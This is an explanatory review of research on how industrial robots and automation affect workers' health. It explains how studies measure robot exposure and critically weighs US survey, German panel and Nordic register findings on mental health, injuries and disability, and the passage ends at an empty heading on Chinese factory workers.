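# Automation and workers' health in surveys, hospital records and disability claims

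## How automation could change workers' health and how studies measure it

Automation means using machines or software to do work that people used to do. Most of the research on its health effects concerns industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that counts them, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that serves more than one purpose, such as welding, painting, assembling or packing. This definition excludes lifts and looms. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*, a review from a Washington research institute, distinguishes robots from artificial intelligence (AI) on the grounds that only robots have to move things.

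Economists looked at how robots affected jobs and wages before they studied health. Automation affects health in several ways, some beneficial and some harmful, so the early results looked contradictory. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found that American areas with more robots had fewer workplace injuries but more deaths from drugs and alcohol.

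### From the machine to the worker's health

Factories tend to give robots heavy and dangerous tasks, such as lifting car parts, welding and working near toxic substances. Workers who stop doing those tasks should have fewer bad backs, burns and cuts. Gihleb and colleagues found part of this shift in American job data. Where robot exposure rose by one standard deviation (about 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers), the share of workers in highly physical occupations fell by about 6 percent of its average. That figure includes only moves between occupations, so it misses changes within a job, such as when a welder keeps the same job title but no longer lifts anything.

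Robots also create hazards. Many cannot sense a person nearby, so factories usually cage them. Installers and maintenance engineers have to go into the cages. In *Sick of Robots*, a study of Norwegian manufacturing, Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) identify them as the workers most likely to suffer new injuries.

Automation can also make the remaining work worse. A worker further down the production line may have to keep up with a machine, repeat a narrower set of movements or meet tighter targets, which harms health through strain injuries and stress. The best direct evidence that work gets worse in this way comes from Antón, Fernández‐Macías and Winter‐Ebmer (2022), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, who followed 80 European regions from 1995 to 2005. They scored the work intensity of industrial jobs from 0 to 100, with a higher score for an easier pace, using survey questions about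 speed, deadlines, time pressure and how far machines or targets set the pace. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the score by roughly 4 to 6 points, more than half a standard deviation. Noise, fumes, heavy loads and awkward postures showed no clear change, which is some evidence against the claim that robots make work physically safer. But the study covered only 7,764 workers across 80 regions and three survey rounds, or about 32 per region in each round, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. The remaining work also does not always become more monotonous. *Automation, AI and the future of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, describes robots taking over repetitive tasks while workers move towards oversight and problem solving.

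Workers who expect a machine to replace them may become anxious or depressed even if their workplace has no robots, and so may their neighbours in other trades. Brookings also points to the strain of adapting, which includes learning new systems, feeling incompetent and coping with breakdowns. All of this harms health, but it can also distort the evidence. Umblijs and Østbakken note that people who feel replaceable may avoid taking sick leave, while those who resent the robots may take more as a form of punishment. Either response changes the number of sick days even if workers' health stays the same.

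Some workers do lose jobs or pay when firms automate. The US added about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1990 and 2007. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), on which most later American work builds, estimated that in the average area this cut the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area that had no exposure. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) used Dutch records to study individual workers. It found that established employees lost about a tenth of a year's earnings over the five years after their firm automated, mostly through days without work, and that benefits replaced only part of the loss. In Norway, *Winners and losers when firms robotize* (Barth, Røed and colleagues, 2026) found lower wages for skilled blue-collar workers and little change for anyone else. Losing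 work and income should worsen health, but how much depends on the country. Gihleb and colleagues cite German research in which robots caused no disruptive job losses, so this route may hardly matter there.

Lastly, automation can affect people who are already unwell. A man with a damaged back may manage a job once a robot does the lifting, so he stays employed and does not claim a disability benefit, a public payment to people whose health limits their ability to work. In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) identify three requirements for an American claim: a health condition that limits work (or the worker's belief that they have one), enough recent earnings to be insured, and a reason to file. Lighter work makes health conditions less limiting, while a layoff gives workers more reason to file. A long spell without a job can leave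 them uninsured, which lowers claims even if their health has not improved. A fall in claims may therefore mean better health, or better jobs for people whose health is the same as before.

Suppose a plant buys a welding robot. The welder breathes fewer fumes, but the packer at the end of the line has to work faster, and a maintenance engineer now has to enter the robot's safety cage. Two colleagues lose their jobs, and a cousin at another plant starts sleeping badly. We can predict the likely direction of each change from theory but not its size, and the net effect depends on the sizes. The measured effect also depends on which outcomes researchers count and when. Injuries could fall in the same year that anxiety rises, and disability claims lag behind the disabilities themselves. Altindag and colleagues cite a median gap of 7.6 months between the onset of a disability and the application,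 with longer delays among people who keep working.

### Local robot exposure

Comparing workplaces with and without robots can give badly misleading estimates of the size of these effects. Brookings reports an estimate, based on 150 warehouses over four years, that those with robots had 50 percent more injuries. But companies may have put robots in the warehouses where people were already getting hurt. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem with four kinds of exposure measure: local robot exposure, occupational risk scores, a firm's own purchases and a worker's reported use.

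Local robot exposure is the standard measure in American studies. No public source counts robots town by town. The IFR publishes counts by country and industry, and Acemoglu and Restrepo turned them into local estimates by assuming that an industry's robots go wherever its workers are. Their unit is the commuting zone, a group of US counties that forms one local labour market; 722 of them cover the mainland. In the form that Gihleb and colleagues use, the formula is:

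**Robot exposure of an area = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the area's employment in a base year) × (robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)**

Two invented towns show how it works.

| Industry | Robots per 1,000 workers, nationwide | Share of jobs in Carford | Share of jobs in Millbrook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| Food processing | 5 | 10% | 20% |
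| Everything else | 0 | 80% | 79% |

Carford's exposure is 0.10 × 100 + 0.10 × 5 = 10.5 robots per 1,000 workers, and Millbrook's is 0.01 × 100 + 0.20 × 5 = 2. If the national figure for car making rises from 100 to 150, Carford's exposure increases by 5 robots per 1,000 workers and Millbrook's by 0.5. Suppose that over the same years the average number of mentally unhealthy days rises by 0.6 in Carford and 0.15 in Millbrook. Carford's increase is then larger by 0.45 days and 4.5 robots per 1,000 workers, so the estimate is 0.1 days per additional robot per 1,000 workers. A real study makes this comparison across hundreds of areas and adjusts for differences such as age and education.

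Studies hold both the job shares and the number of workers in each industry at their base-year values, usually those of 1990, so a town's score does not change merely because people leave its factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtract the robots that an industry would have added to keep pace with its growing output. This correction makes little difference in most industries.

Economists call this a shift-share design. The shares are each town's industry mix, and the shifts are the national changes by industry. About an eighth of the instruments in working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research are labeled shift-share, according to *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024).

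The measure can be wrong about how many robots a place has. Carford's score would still be 10.5 if its plant had never bought a robot. *Robot Hubs* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) used a census survey of American factories and found that some places have far more robots than their industries and manufacturing employment would predict. About 30 percent of robots in the IFR counts aren't assigned to a listed industry, so researchers divide them among industries proportionally, and the US counts have an industry breakdown only from 2004. The score also describes a whole place, so it can't show which residents work near a robot. This is a weakness for studying injuries but closer to an advantage for studying fear and job loss, which also affect people whose employers have no robots.

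### The European instrument

Suppose American carmakers run into financial trouble, lay off workers and buy robots to cut costs. Health in Carford gets worse as its robot exposure rises, but the layoffs caused the decline and would have caused it without the robots. Researchers using the formula cannot distinguish this decline from one caused by robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used European data to isolate the part of robot growth that had nothing to do with American conditions. If car plants in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden were also adding robots quickly, the likely cause was that robots had become better at making cars. They chose these countries because all five were ahead of the United States in robotics, and left out Germany because it was too far ahead to be a useful guide. Their instrumental variable, an outside source of variation in exposure, uses the same formula but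 replaces American robot growth with European robot growth and takes each area's job shares from 1970, before robots mattered.

In the example, suppose European car plants added 40 robots per 1,000 workers and food plants added none. If car making provided 12 percent of jobs in Carford in 1970 and 1 percent in Millbrook, the instrument predicts a rise of 4.8 robots per 1,000 workers in Carford and 0.4 in Millbrook. The researcher first estimates how much of the actual American rise the European figures can predict, then compares health with that predicted part alone. This excludes whatever was peculiar to American carmakers. Later studies vary the method. Gihleb and colleagues use data from nine European countries, and Altindag and colleagues use European robot growth from 1994 to 2004 to predict American growth from 2004 to 2016.

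The method fails if something else affected the same industries in both the United States and Europe. Chinese competition is the most obvious possibility, since it could have pushed factories everywhere to automate and to cut jobs. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that, within manufacturing, the industries that adopted the most robots tended to be those where Chinese imports grew less, with a correlation of −0.39. They also found no link between an area's later robot exposure and its employment and wage trends from 1970 to 1990. These results are reassuring for research on jobs, but a health study has to repeat the check on earlier trends using health data.

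Borusyak and colleagues describe two situations in which such a design is credible. In the first, the shifts are as good as random across many industries, so it does not matter that towns differ. In the second, towns with different industries would have followed the same trend without robots. American robot studies have to rely on the second, because car making supplies so much of the variation that they effectively have only a couple of independent shifts. They must therefore assume that health in car towns would otherwise have moved as it did elsewhere. There is some reason to doubt this, because earlier research that Gihleb and colleagues cite links closures of car assembly plants to opioid deaths.

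### Occupational risk scores

Surveys often record a person's occupation but nothing about machines, so researchers assign each occupation a score. An automation risk score estimates how much of the occupation's work machines could do. Routine task intensity, an older proxy for this risk, measures how much of the job consists of repetitive tasks that follow set rules. These scores are easy to use, cover office work and AI as well as factories, and are more specific to the individual than a local average.

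Exposure scores do not measure whether employers have adopted the technology. The OECD, which publishes an AI exposure measure of this kind, states that actual impacts will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that such scores leave out how other industries and occupations respond when one of them automates. People in occupations at high risk of automation also often have lower pay and less control over their day, and both could harm their health even without automation.

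An automation risk score also can't substitute for a count of robots. Altindag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.15 across commuting zones between the share of routine jobs and robot exposure. Two studies of "automation" may therefore cover largely different people if one measures risk and the other measures robot exposure.

### A firm's own purchases, before and after

Where records allow, researchers can measure automation in individual firms. Umblijs and Østbakken use Norwegian customs data and treat the first year a manufacturer imported an industrial robot as the year it automated. This works because Norway makes few robots outside the oil, gas and underwater industries, and yearly imports closely match the IFR's counts. Bessen and colleagues use Dutch company accounts, which record spending on outside automation services, including self-service checkouts, warehouse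 systems and automated customer service. They look for spikes, years when this spending, relative to other costs, was at least three times the firm's usual level. About 29 percent of their 35,567 firms had a spike between 2000 and 2016.

When the date of a firm's first robot purchase is known, researchers can compare its workers' sick leave before and after. They also need a comparison group, because sick leave might have changed everywhere. Firms that never automate are a poor choice, since Bessen and colleagues found that automating and non-automating firms were already on different employment paths. Umblijs and Østbakken therefore compare firms that bought their first robot in, say, 2006 with firms that bought theirs in 2011 or later, and follow both groups from 2003 to 2010. With invented numbers, if sick leave rises from 10 to 13 days a year at the early buyers and from 10 to 11 at the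 later ones, the estimated effect is 2 days. Sick leave should follow the same trend in both groups before the early buyers get their robots, and researchers can check this using data from those years.

Of these designs, this one comes closest to observing the people who work alongside the machines, but it has gaps. The Dutch data do not show which technology a firm bought or what job each employee did. The Norwegian comparison of individuals includes only people who stayed with the same firm throughout, so it leaves out anyone the robot displaced. Firms may also buy robots while rebuilding the plant, and the building work or new layout could affect health too, so Umblijs and Østbakken rerun their estimates without firms that had made unusually large investments in buildings. Neither design measures health effects on nearby workers at other companies who are frightened by the automation.

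### What workers report

The simplest measure is to ask people whether they use a robot, an AI tool or some other new technology at work. Surveys can measure AI use, which customs records don't capture. They also identify users directly and can record how often people use the technology and for what.

Surveys that ask workers whether they use a technology reach only people who still have a job, and they overlook those who worry about a technology they have never used. Users also differ from non-users to begin with. For example, an employer may give AI tools to its most capable staff, or to its most overloaded. When the same questionnaire asks about stress, a person's mood that day can affect both answers. Following the same people over several years helps account for fixed differences between them, but it doesn't separate the effect of a new tool from that of a new boss when a job change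 brings both.

### Health outcomes from mildest to gravest

Each study also needs a measure of health, which comes either from what people report in surveys or from administrative records. These records are created when someone receives treatment, gets a benefit or dies, and not for research. The Nordic countries link them person by person for the whole population, and researchers call the result register data. For the United States, Gihleb and colleagues use a telephone survey to measure mentally unhealthy days, and employers' reports and death records for their other health measures. Surveys and records can show different changes in health over the same period, partly because a record exists only if somebody sees a doctor, reports an accident or files a claim.

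| Outcome | Who records it |
|---|---|
| Stress, anxiety and low job satisfaction | Survey interviewers, from workers' own answers |
| Mentally unhealthy days | The US Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey that asks on how many of the past 30 days a person's mental health was not good |
| Prescribed medicines | Pharmacies, whose sales feed national registers in the Nordic countries |
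| Sick leave | Doctors, who in Norway must certify absences longer than three or eight days, depending on the employer |
| Work injuries | Employers, who in the United States report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Hospital stays | Hospitals, which log the dates and the diagnosis |
| Disability benefit claims | The agency that pays: in the United States the Social Security Administration, which logs an application for Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) whether or not it later grants it |
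| Deaths | Doctors and coroners, through death certificates that state the cause |

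## US survey evidence on mentally unhealthy days

The main American evidence on robots and mental health comes from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs every year with the states. The survey does not include questions about robots. Interviewers call randomly chosen numbers and reach more than 400,000 adults a year. They speak to people in ordinary households, including the retired, students and the unemployed, but not to people in prisons or nursing homes.

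### The question and its average

In the question on mentally unhealthy days, mental health includes stress, depression and problems with emotions. Answers run from 0 to 30, and people with no bad days count as zeros in the average. If seven out of ten people answer 0 and the others answer 2, 5 and 30, the average is 3.7 days, mostly because of the person who answered 30.

In *US Workers' Self-Reported Mental Health Outcomes by Industry and Occupation*, Sussell, Yeoman and colleagues (2025) found that 4.1 percent of American workers reported 30 mentally unhealthy days out of 30. These workers account for about 1.2 days of the overall average of about 3.2. A rise in the average could therefore mean that many people feel slightly worse or that a few more feel bad all month.

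People who report many mentally unhealthy days usually also report several symptoms of depression on standard questionnaires, so the answers reflect real distress, including distress that never reaches a doctor. However, fewer than half of the people sampled between 2015 and 2019 took part. Statisticians weight the answers so that each state's sample matches its population on traits such as age and sex, but weighting can't fully correct for depressed people being less willing to talk to an interviewer. The weights are also designed for state estimates, and the average for a small commuting zone may come from few interviews.

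### Levels by industry and occupation

Sussell and colleagues used survey answers from about 536,000 employed and self-employed people in 37 states between 2015 and 2019. The 14.2 percent of workers whom a health professional had ever told they had a depressive disorder averaged 9.5 mentally unhealthy days, and the other workers averaged 2.2. Both means include people who reported no such days. Combining them gives a mean of about 3.2 days for all workers, not the 9.5 that the abstract appears to give. Outside mining and oil and gas, men averaged 2.7 days and women 3.9.

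The last column of the table makes the same calculation for selected industries.

| Industry | Ever diagnosed with depression | Mean days, diagnosed | Mean days, others | Mean days, everyone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 13.2% | 8.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Construction | 8.9% | 9.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Manufacturing | 12.2% | 9.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Transport and warehousing | 11.2% | 10.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
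| Health care and social assistance | 18.2% | 8.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Retail | 17.7% | 11.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 18.4% | 11.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The calculated mean number of mentally unhealthy days ranges by occupation from 2.2 among extraction workers, such as miners, to 4.9 among people who prepare and serve food. Production workers, the group most likely to work near an industrial robot, average 3.0.

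Manufacturing has by far the most robots per worker, yet its workers report slightly fewer mentally unhealthy days than the average worker. This may be partly because men report fewer such days and hold most factory jobs. But even after adjusting for sex, age, education and other traits, Sussell and colleagues found that manufacturing workers were about as likely as public administration workers to report 14 or more such days. In hotels and restaurants, the adjusted rate was 27 percent higher than in public administration.

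Researchers can't tell from these levels how robots affect mental health. A welder who loses a factory job is counted in the retail figures after finding work in a shop, but isn't in any of the figures while unemployed. Researchers need to know how mental health changed in the places where robots arrived.

### Robot exposure from 2005 to 2011

Gihleb and colleagues averaged the BRFSS answers for each commuting zone in each year from 2005 to 2011, which gave them 4,245 observations. They then estimated an equation of this form:

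**Average bad days in an area in a given year = a constant for the area + a constant for the year + β × the area's robot exposure that year + an error term**

The first two terms are fixed effects. The area constant accounts for anything about a place that stays the same over the seven years, such as a long history of poverty, and the year constant accounts for anything that changes equally across the country. With these differences removed, β shows whether bad days rose more in areas where robot exposure also rose more. The researchers weight each area by its population, so larger areas count for more in the estimate.

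They estimated β twice, first directly and then with an instrument based on European robot use. For each industry, the instrument was robot use at the 30th percentile of nine European countries, a level that American adoption has tracked closely. The mean number of mentally unhealthy days was 3.71, with a standard deviation of 1.38.

| Estimate | Extra bad days for one standard deviation more exposure (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers) | As a share of the mean | Effect of the actual rise (0.37 robots per 1,000 workers) |
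|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.31 | 8.4% | 0.09 days, or 2.3% |
| With the European instrument | 0.56 | 14.9% | 0.15 days, or 4.1% |

Gihleb and colleagues emphasise their instrumented estimate, in which a one-standard-deviation rise in robots per 1,000 workers increases bad days by 14.9 percent, or 0.40 standard deviations. The average area had a much smaller rise between 2005 and 2011, from 1.34 to 1.71 robots per 1,000 workers. That increase of 0.37 is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Brookings restates the result as 11.5 percent more bad days for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, but one additional robot is still nearly three times the average rise.

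The instrumented estimate implies that the rise that took place added about 0.15 mentally unhealthy days per adult per month, or just under two a year. The average would increase by the same amount if one adult in 200 went from no bad days a month to 30. Given the standard error, the increase could plausibly be roughly 2 to 6 percent of the mean.

The 4 percent figure also depends on the assumption that robots had no effect common to all areas, because the design compares areas with one another and would miss such an effect. If news reports about automation worried people in Carford and Millbrook equally, the constant for the year would absorb the effect of that worry.

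### How firm the estimate is

By the usual calculation, chance would produce a result this strong less than once in a thousand tries. Gihleb and colleagues also ran a wild cluster bootstrap, a simulation-based test that is more reliable when areas differ greatly in size and influence. It gave a probability of 4 in 100, just under the conventional threshold of 5 in 100.

The instrumented estimate for mentally unhealthy days is nearly 80 percent larger than the direct one, which is another reason for caution. The exposure formula already uses national robot growth and old industry shares, so the European instrument shouldn't change the estimate much, and it hardly changed the one for drug and alcohol deaths in the same paper. The direct estimate may be too low because it measures exposure poorly, or the instrument may reflect something else that happened to the same industries. Sampling error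 could also account for much of the gap. Until the reason for the gap is known, 2 to 4 percent is a fairer summary of the two estimates than 4 percent alone.

The result also depends heavily on one industry, electronics. Gihleb and colleagues calculated each industry's weight in the instrumented comparison and found 0.78 for electronics, 0.15 for basic metals and only 0.04 for car making. Car making dominates research on earlier decades, but this result comes mostly from comparing places that made electronics with places that did not. Anything else that harmed electronics towns in those years could be mistaken for an effect of robots.

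The researchers tested for this by allowing separate trends in areas with high and low electronics employment, which changed the estimate only from 0.555 to 0.548. Leaving out the electronics sector gave an estimate of 0.537. Controls for Chinese import competition and for trends in manufacturing areas also made almost no difference.

These checks help, but the electronics check is coarse. It splits areas into only two groups, so a town with slightly more electronics jobs than usual is grouped with one that depends on them. The trade and manufacturing checks may also be weaker than they look. In the paper's analysis of injuries, adding such controls cut the F statistic, which measures how well European robot growth predicts the American exposure measure, by more than half. In the analysis of mentally unhealthy days, it fell only from 407 to about 402, which suggests that the controls removed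 little of the variation.

### Residents, not co-workers

The survey covers adults living in an area, many of whom have no job. Of the roughly 1.06 million respondents whose employment status Sussell and colleagues had for their later period, only about half were working. The survey therefore can't support the description in a University of Pittsburgh article on the research, which was headlined *Robots are driving their US co-workers to substance abuse* and described the people affected as Americans who "work alongside industrial robots".

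The size of the estimate also makes it unlikely that the effect comes from people who work beside robots. About 4 percent of those respondents worked in manufacturing. If the true share of adults was 5 percent and robots affected nobody else, manufacturing workers would have needed about three more mentally unhealthy days a month to raise the average for all adults by 0.15 days. That would roughly double their usual number. Most of them don't work beside a robot, so the increase among those who do would have to be even larger.

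If the estimate is right, most of the extra bad days occur among people who don't work near robots. Job loss could explain some of these days, since Gihleb and colleagues confirm that employment and wages fell in the more exposed areas, but too few people lose jobs to explain most of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1990 to 2007 implies that one more robot per 1,000 workers puts about four adults in every 1,000 out of work. Even if all four went from no bad days to 30, the average would rise by 0.12 days, compared with the instrumented estimate of 0.41 days for the same increase in robots. Unless that estimate is too high, lower pay, strain on families and worry among people who still have jobs would have to account for most of the difference.

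In a survey led by Jack Tsai, *Job automation and concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), 57.5 percent of 6,607 low- and middle-income American adults were concerned about job automation. They answered in May and June 2020, when many people had other reasons to fear for their jobs. Worry this common could explain the BRFSS result, but only if it grew faster where robot exposure grew faster, which neither survey measures.

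Gihleb and colleagues found little sign that people moved into more stressful occupations. The share of workers in jobs with a high psychological burden rose by 0.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The measure of psychological burden, like the paper's measure of physical work, does not capture changes within a job.

### Changes in population and the recession

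The BRFSS interviews different people each year, so if healthy workers leave an area after its factories automate, the average number of mentally unhealthy days can rise without any change in anyone's mental health. Researchers can partly check for this by controlling for residents' age, sex and education. Gihleb and colleagues used these controls for injuries, but not in their published checks on mentally unhealthy days.

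The survey's coverage also changed in 2011, the last year of the study, when it began including people on mobile phones. The constant for that year removes the national effect of this change, but not a larger effect in places where more people had given up their landlines.

The Great Recession, which began in December 2007, is a more serious problem. It fell in the middle of the study period and hit factory towns hard. Robot adoption also moved with the economy. The Century Foundation, a research institute, measured robot use across more than 250 metropolitan areas and found that it "plummeted" during the recession. The European instrument only partly corrects for this, because the downturn hit Europe at the same time and may have affected the same industries.

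Gihleb and colleagues repeated a version of their injury analysis using only the years up to 2007, and the result held. They also showed that injuries had not already been falling faster between 1996 and 2001 in the areas that later gained the most exposure. They report neither check for mentally unhealthy days, though both look feasible because BRFSS data on these days go back to 1993. Without these checks, it remains possible that mental health in the exposed areas was already getting worse or that the recession caused the decline.

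The result may not apply to later years either. ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023), a think-tank summary of research by John Chung and Yong Suk Lee, reports that between 2005 and 2016 robots first lowered employment and wages in affected areas, and then the effect reversed as firms and workers adjusted. The harm to mental health should have faded after 2011 if it came mainly from lost jobs and pay, but it could have continued even as employment recovered if it came from fear of replacement.

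### Better self-rated health among low-skilled Americans

Another study of American areas, Gunadi and Ryu's *Does the rise of robotic technology make people healthier?* (2021), suggests the opposite. It uses the Current Population Survey, the government household survey behind the official unemployment rate. In one of the survey's supplements, people rate their general health on a five-step scale from excellent to poor. Like Gihleb and colleagues, Gunadi and Ryu use a shift-share design, but with cities instead of commuting zones.

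Gunadi and Ryu found that a 10 percent increase in robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about a 10 percent fall in the share of low-skilled people reporting poor health. This is a relative fall, so a share of 8 percent, for example, would drop to about 7.2 percent. They attribute part of the improvement to changes in the tasks people do at work and part to a reduction in unhealthy behaviour.

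Robots take over heavy work that low-skilled people often do, so a fall in poor health is plausible, but the size of the estimate is hard to believe. At the 2005 average, 10 percent more robots means one extra robot for about every 7,500 workers. One machine can't relieve enough people of lifting to remove a tenth of all poor health among the low-skilled. Applied to the whole rise in robots from 2005 to 2011, the estimate would imply that poor health in this group fell by roughly a quarter. As with the BRFSS result, either the effect spread well beyond the people near the machines or the estimate includes the effect of something other than robots.

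Both findings could still be right about the direction of change, because the two questions measure different things. A former welder whose back has stopped hurting may no longer rate his health as poor, but he may report more days of stress if he expects the plant to close. Gihleb and colleagues found fewer workplace injuries in the areas where mentally unhealthy days increased. Brookings describes a similar pattern in a study of Chinese manufacturing workers by Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023), in which those more exposed to robots were less likely to become ill or injured but had worse mental health.

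The two American studies also cover different people. Gunadi and Ryu's result is for the low-skilled, who have the most to gain from lighter work, while the BRFSS averages cover all adults. An office worker or shopkeeper in a factory town has no heavy lifting for automation to take over, but may still lose customers or worry about a spouse's job.

Together, the two studies make general decline in exposed areas a less likely alternative explanation. If these areas had simply been declining, their low-skilled residents should have rated their overall health as worse, but Gunadi and Ryu found the reverse. This argument is only suggestive, because the studies use different surveys and different groups of people.

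The BRFSS allows a direct comparison because it also asks respondents to rate their general health and count the days when their physical health was not good. Researchers could run the same analysis on these two answers and on mentally unhealthy days, separately for people with and without a college education. If lighter work and greater insecurity explain the two results, physical health should improve mainly among the less educated, while mentally unhealthy days should rise more widely. If mentally unhealthy days rise only in electronics towns during the recession years, robots are probably not the cause.

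## Surveys that follow workers exposed to robots and automation risk

A panel survey interviews the same people each time, unlike the US telephone survey. The German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) has done this since 1984, and several teams have linked its answers to robot counts or automation risk scores. Two of those teams studied exposure to robots and reached different conclusions about mental health.

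### Comparing workers with themselves

Suppose two workers rate their health from 0 to 10. Petra assembles cars and gives hers a 6, while Jonas works in a bank and gives his an 8. Ten years later, car plants have many more robots, banks still have none, and the scores are 5.5 and 7.8. A survey taken only at the end would find a gap of 2.3 points, but 2 of those points were there at the start. Petra's score fell by 0.5 and Jonas's by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the robots is a fall of 0.3 points. With thousands of workers, researchers use the same kind of equation as for American areas, but with a constant for each worker instead of each area. This constant accounts for everything about a person that stays the same, such as a difficult childhood or a habit of giving low scores. Healthy workers who move away are also less of a problem than in the American survey.

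Like the area comparisons, this method can't separate the effects of robots from those of other changes that reach the same workers at the same time, such as a fall in orders at Petra's plant. People who become very ill may also stop answering the surveys. Workers whose exposure never changes provide almost no information about its effect, which matters a great deal for studies of automation risk.

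### Less disability among German workers

Gihleb and colleagues added a German analysis to their American one. They followed 6,228 workers from every sector who were in the panel in 1994, using their answers up to 2016. They measured each person's exposure as the number of robots per 1,000 workers in that person's 1994 industry. Fixing the industry prevents a distortion that would arise if unwell people moved away from robots, but it also means that a welder who became a bus driver in 1998 still counts as exposed.

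A rise of one standard deviation in exposure lowered the share of people reporting a doctor-assessed disability by 0.3 percentage points, or 5 percent of the 6.4 percent average. This measure comes from survey answers, not disability benefit claims. The share of people working in highly physical occupations fell by 0.8 points, or 4 percent. In the years before 2000, when the panel still asked about accidents at work, the chance of having one fell by 1.8 points. These last two results were borderline, and chance could explain them more easily than the fall in disability.

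These effects are for a very large change in exposure. The paper's conversions imply that one standard deviation is about 18 robots per 1,000 workers, compared with 1.34 in the American analysis, because exposure varies far more between industries than between areas. Average German exposure rose by 5.6 robots per 1,000 workers over the period. By the main estimate, that rise would have reduced reported disability by less than 2 percent.

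Gihleb and colleagues also used a measure of robot exposure based on schooling. German children enter different school tracks at about the age of ten, and many later train for a specific occupation. The researchers used a person's training to calculate the probability of working in each industry, then averaged the industries' robot numbers, weighted by those probabilities. A teenager who trained as a metalworker in the 1980s could hardly have chosen the trade with future robots in mind. This measure gave much larger falls, of 29 percent in disability and 16 percent in highly physical work, but both estimates were imprecise. Robot growth from 1994 to 2000 did not predict changes in disability, accidents or physical work from 1984 to 1990, so these outcomes do not seem to have been changing differently for the exposed workers beforehand.

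Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect on mental health, which they measured by whether a person's occupation scored high for psychological burden and by how satisfied the person was with work and with life. None of these measures covers symptoms such as anxiety or low mood. The satisfaction results are precise, however. The 95 percent range for life satisfaction excludes a fall of more than about 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and satisfaction with work rose by 0.37 points with the training-based measure.

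### Worse mental health in the same panel

Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner (2024), in *Are They Coming for Us?*, used the same panel to study workers in 14 manufacturing industries up to 2018. They found that mental health deteriorated as robots spread. They measured mental health with a score from a short questionnaire, which the panel has included every second year since 2002.

The effect is small. According to the summary in *From Efficiency to Illness* (Vasiakina and Dudel, 2024), a 1 percent increase in an industry's robots relative to its employment lowered the average worker's score by 0.0047 points. The score has a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. If every 1 percent increase does the same harm, doubling that ratio lowers the score by about a third of a point, or 3 percent of a standard deviation.

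In an earlier version of the study, Abeliansky and Beulmann (2019) estimated that 10 percent more robots lowered mental health by 0.59 percent of a standard deviation, which is close to the later result. For rubber and plastics, where robots per worker had grown by about 2,000 percent, they multiplied 0.59 by 200 and calculated a fall of 118 percent of a standard deviation. A fall of about 19 percent is much more plausible, because it takes only about 32 successive increases of 10 percent to reach 21 times the starting level.

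The 2024 study used mediation analysis to find out why mental health worsened. This method estimates how much robots increase, for example, worry about losing a job, and multiplies that by how strongly the worry is associated with worse mental health. The main routes were worry about job security and a weaker sense of achievement at work. Klaus Prettner, in WU Vienna's *Humans vs. machines?* (2024), ruled out a direct effect from a general dislike of technology. However, people who are already depressed tend to worry more about their jobs and feel that they achieve less, so poor mental health may explain part of these associations.

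The 2019 version found that younger workers and those in middle-level occupations suffered most, while the 2024 version found that workers near retirement and those in low-skilled or routine jobs did. The later version covers four more years and groups the industries differently. If those changes are enough to reverse the pattern, neither version reliably shows which workers need help.

### Why the German results differ

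| | Gihleb and colleagues | Abeliansky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | All sectors, in the panel in 1994 | 14 manufacturing industries |
| Years | 1994–2016 | 2002–2018 |
| Robot exposure | Robots per 1,000 workers in the person's 1994 industry | Robots relative to employment in the industry, in percentage changes |
| Mental health measure | Psychological burden of the occupation, work satisfaction, life satisfaction | Mental health score from a questionnaire |
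| Method | Worker constants, with a second estimate based on vocational training | Instrumental variable and mediation analysis |

The choice of outcome probably matters more than the difference in method that Gihleb and colleagues point to. Someone can sleep badly for fear of losing a job and still be fairly satisfied with life. The occupational burden score is even less sensitive, since it changes only when a person moves to another occupation. Gihleb and colleagues could have used the panel's mental health score for the later years, but they report no results for it.

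The difference in outcomes measured can't fully explain why the studies conflict, though. If robots weaken workers' sense of achievement, satisfaction with work should fall too, but Gihleb and colleagues found that it either rose or did not change. The studies may also conflict because they compare different workers. In an all-sector sample, much of the comparison is between factory workers and people in shops, offices and hospitals, whereas the manufacturing sample compares factory workers with one another.

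The exposure measures also weight industries differently. Robots per 1,000 workers rose most in car making, while the largest percentage increases came in industries that started with few robots, such as rubber and plastics. The measures may also use different employment figures. Gihleb and colleagues held each industry's workforce at its 1990 level. If Abeliansky and colleagues updated theirs each year, exposure would also rise whenever an industry shed workers, and layoffs can harm mental health even when robots didn't cause them.

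Neither team reports what happens when it changes only one of these choices. Until someone does, the best reading of the two results together is that factory workers' mental health declined slightly, but the decline was too small or too specific to show up in the life satisfaction of the whole workforce.

### Chinese factory workers

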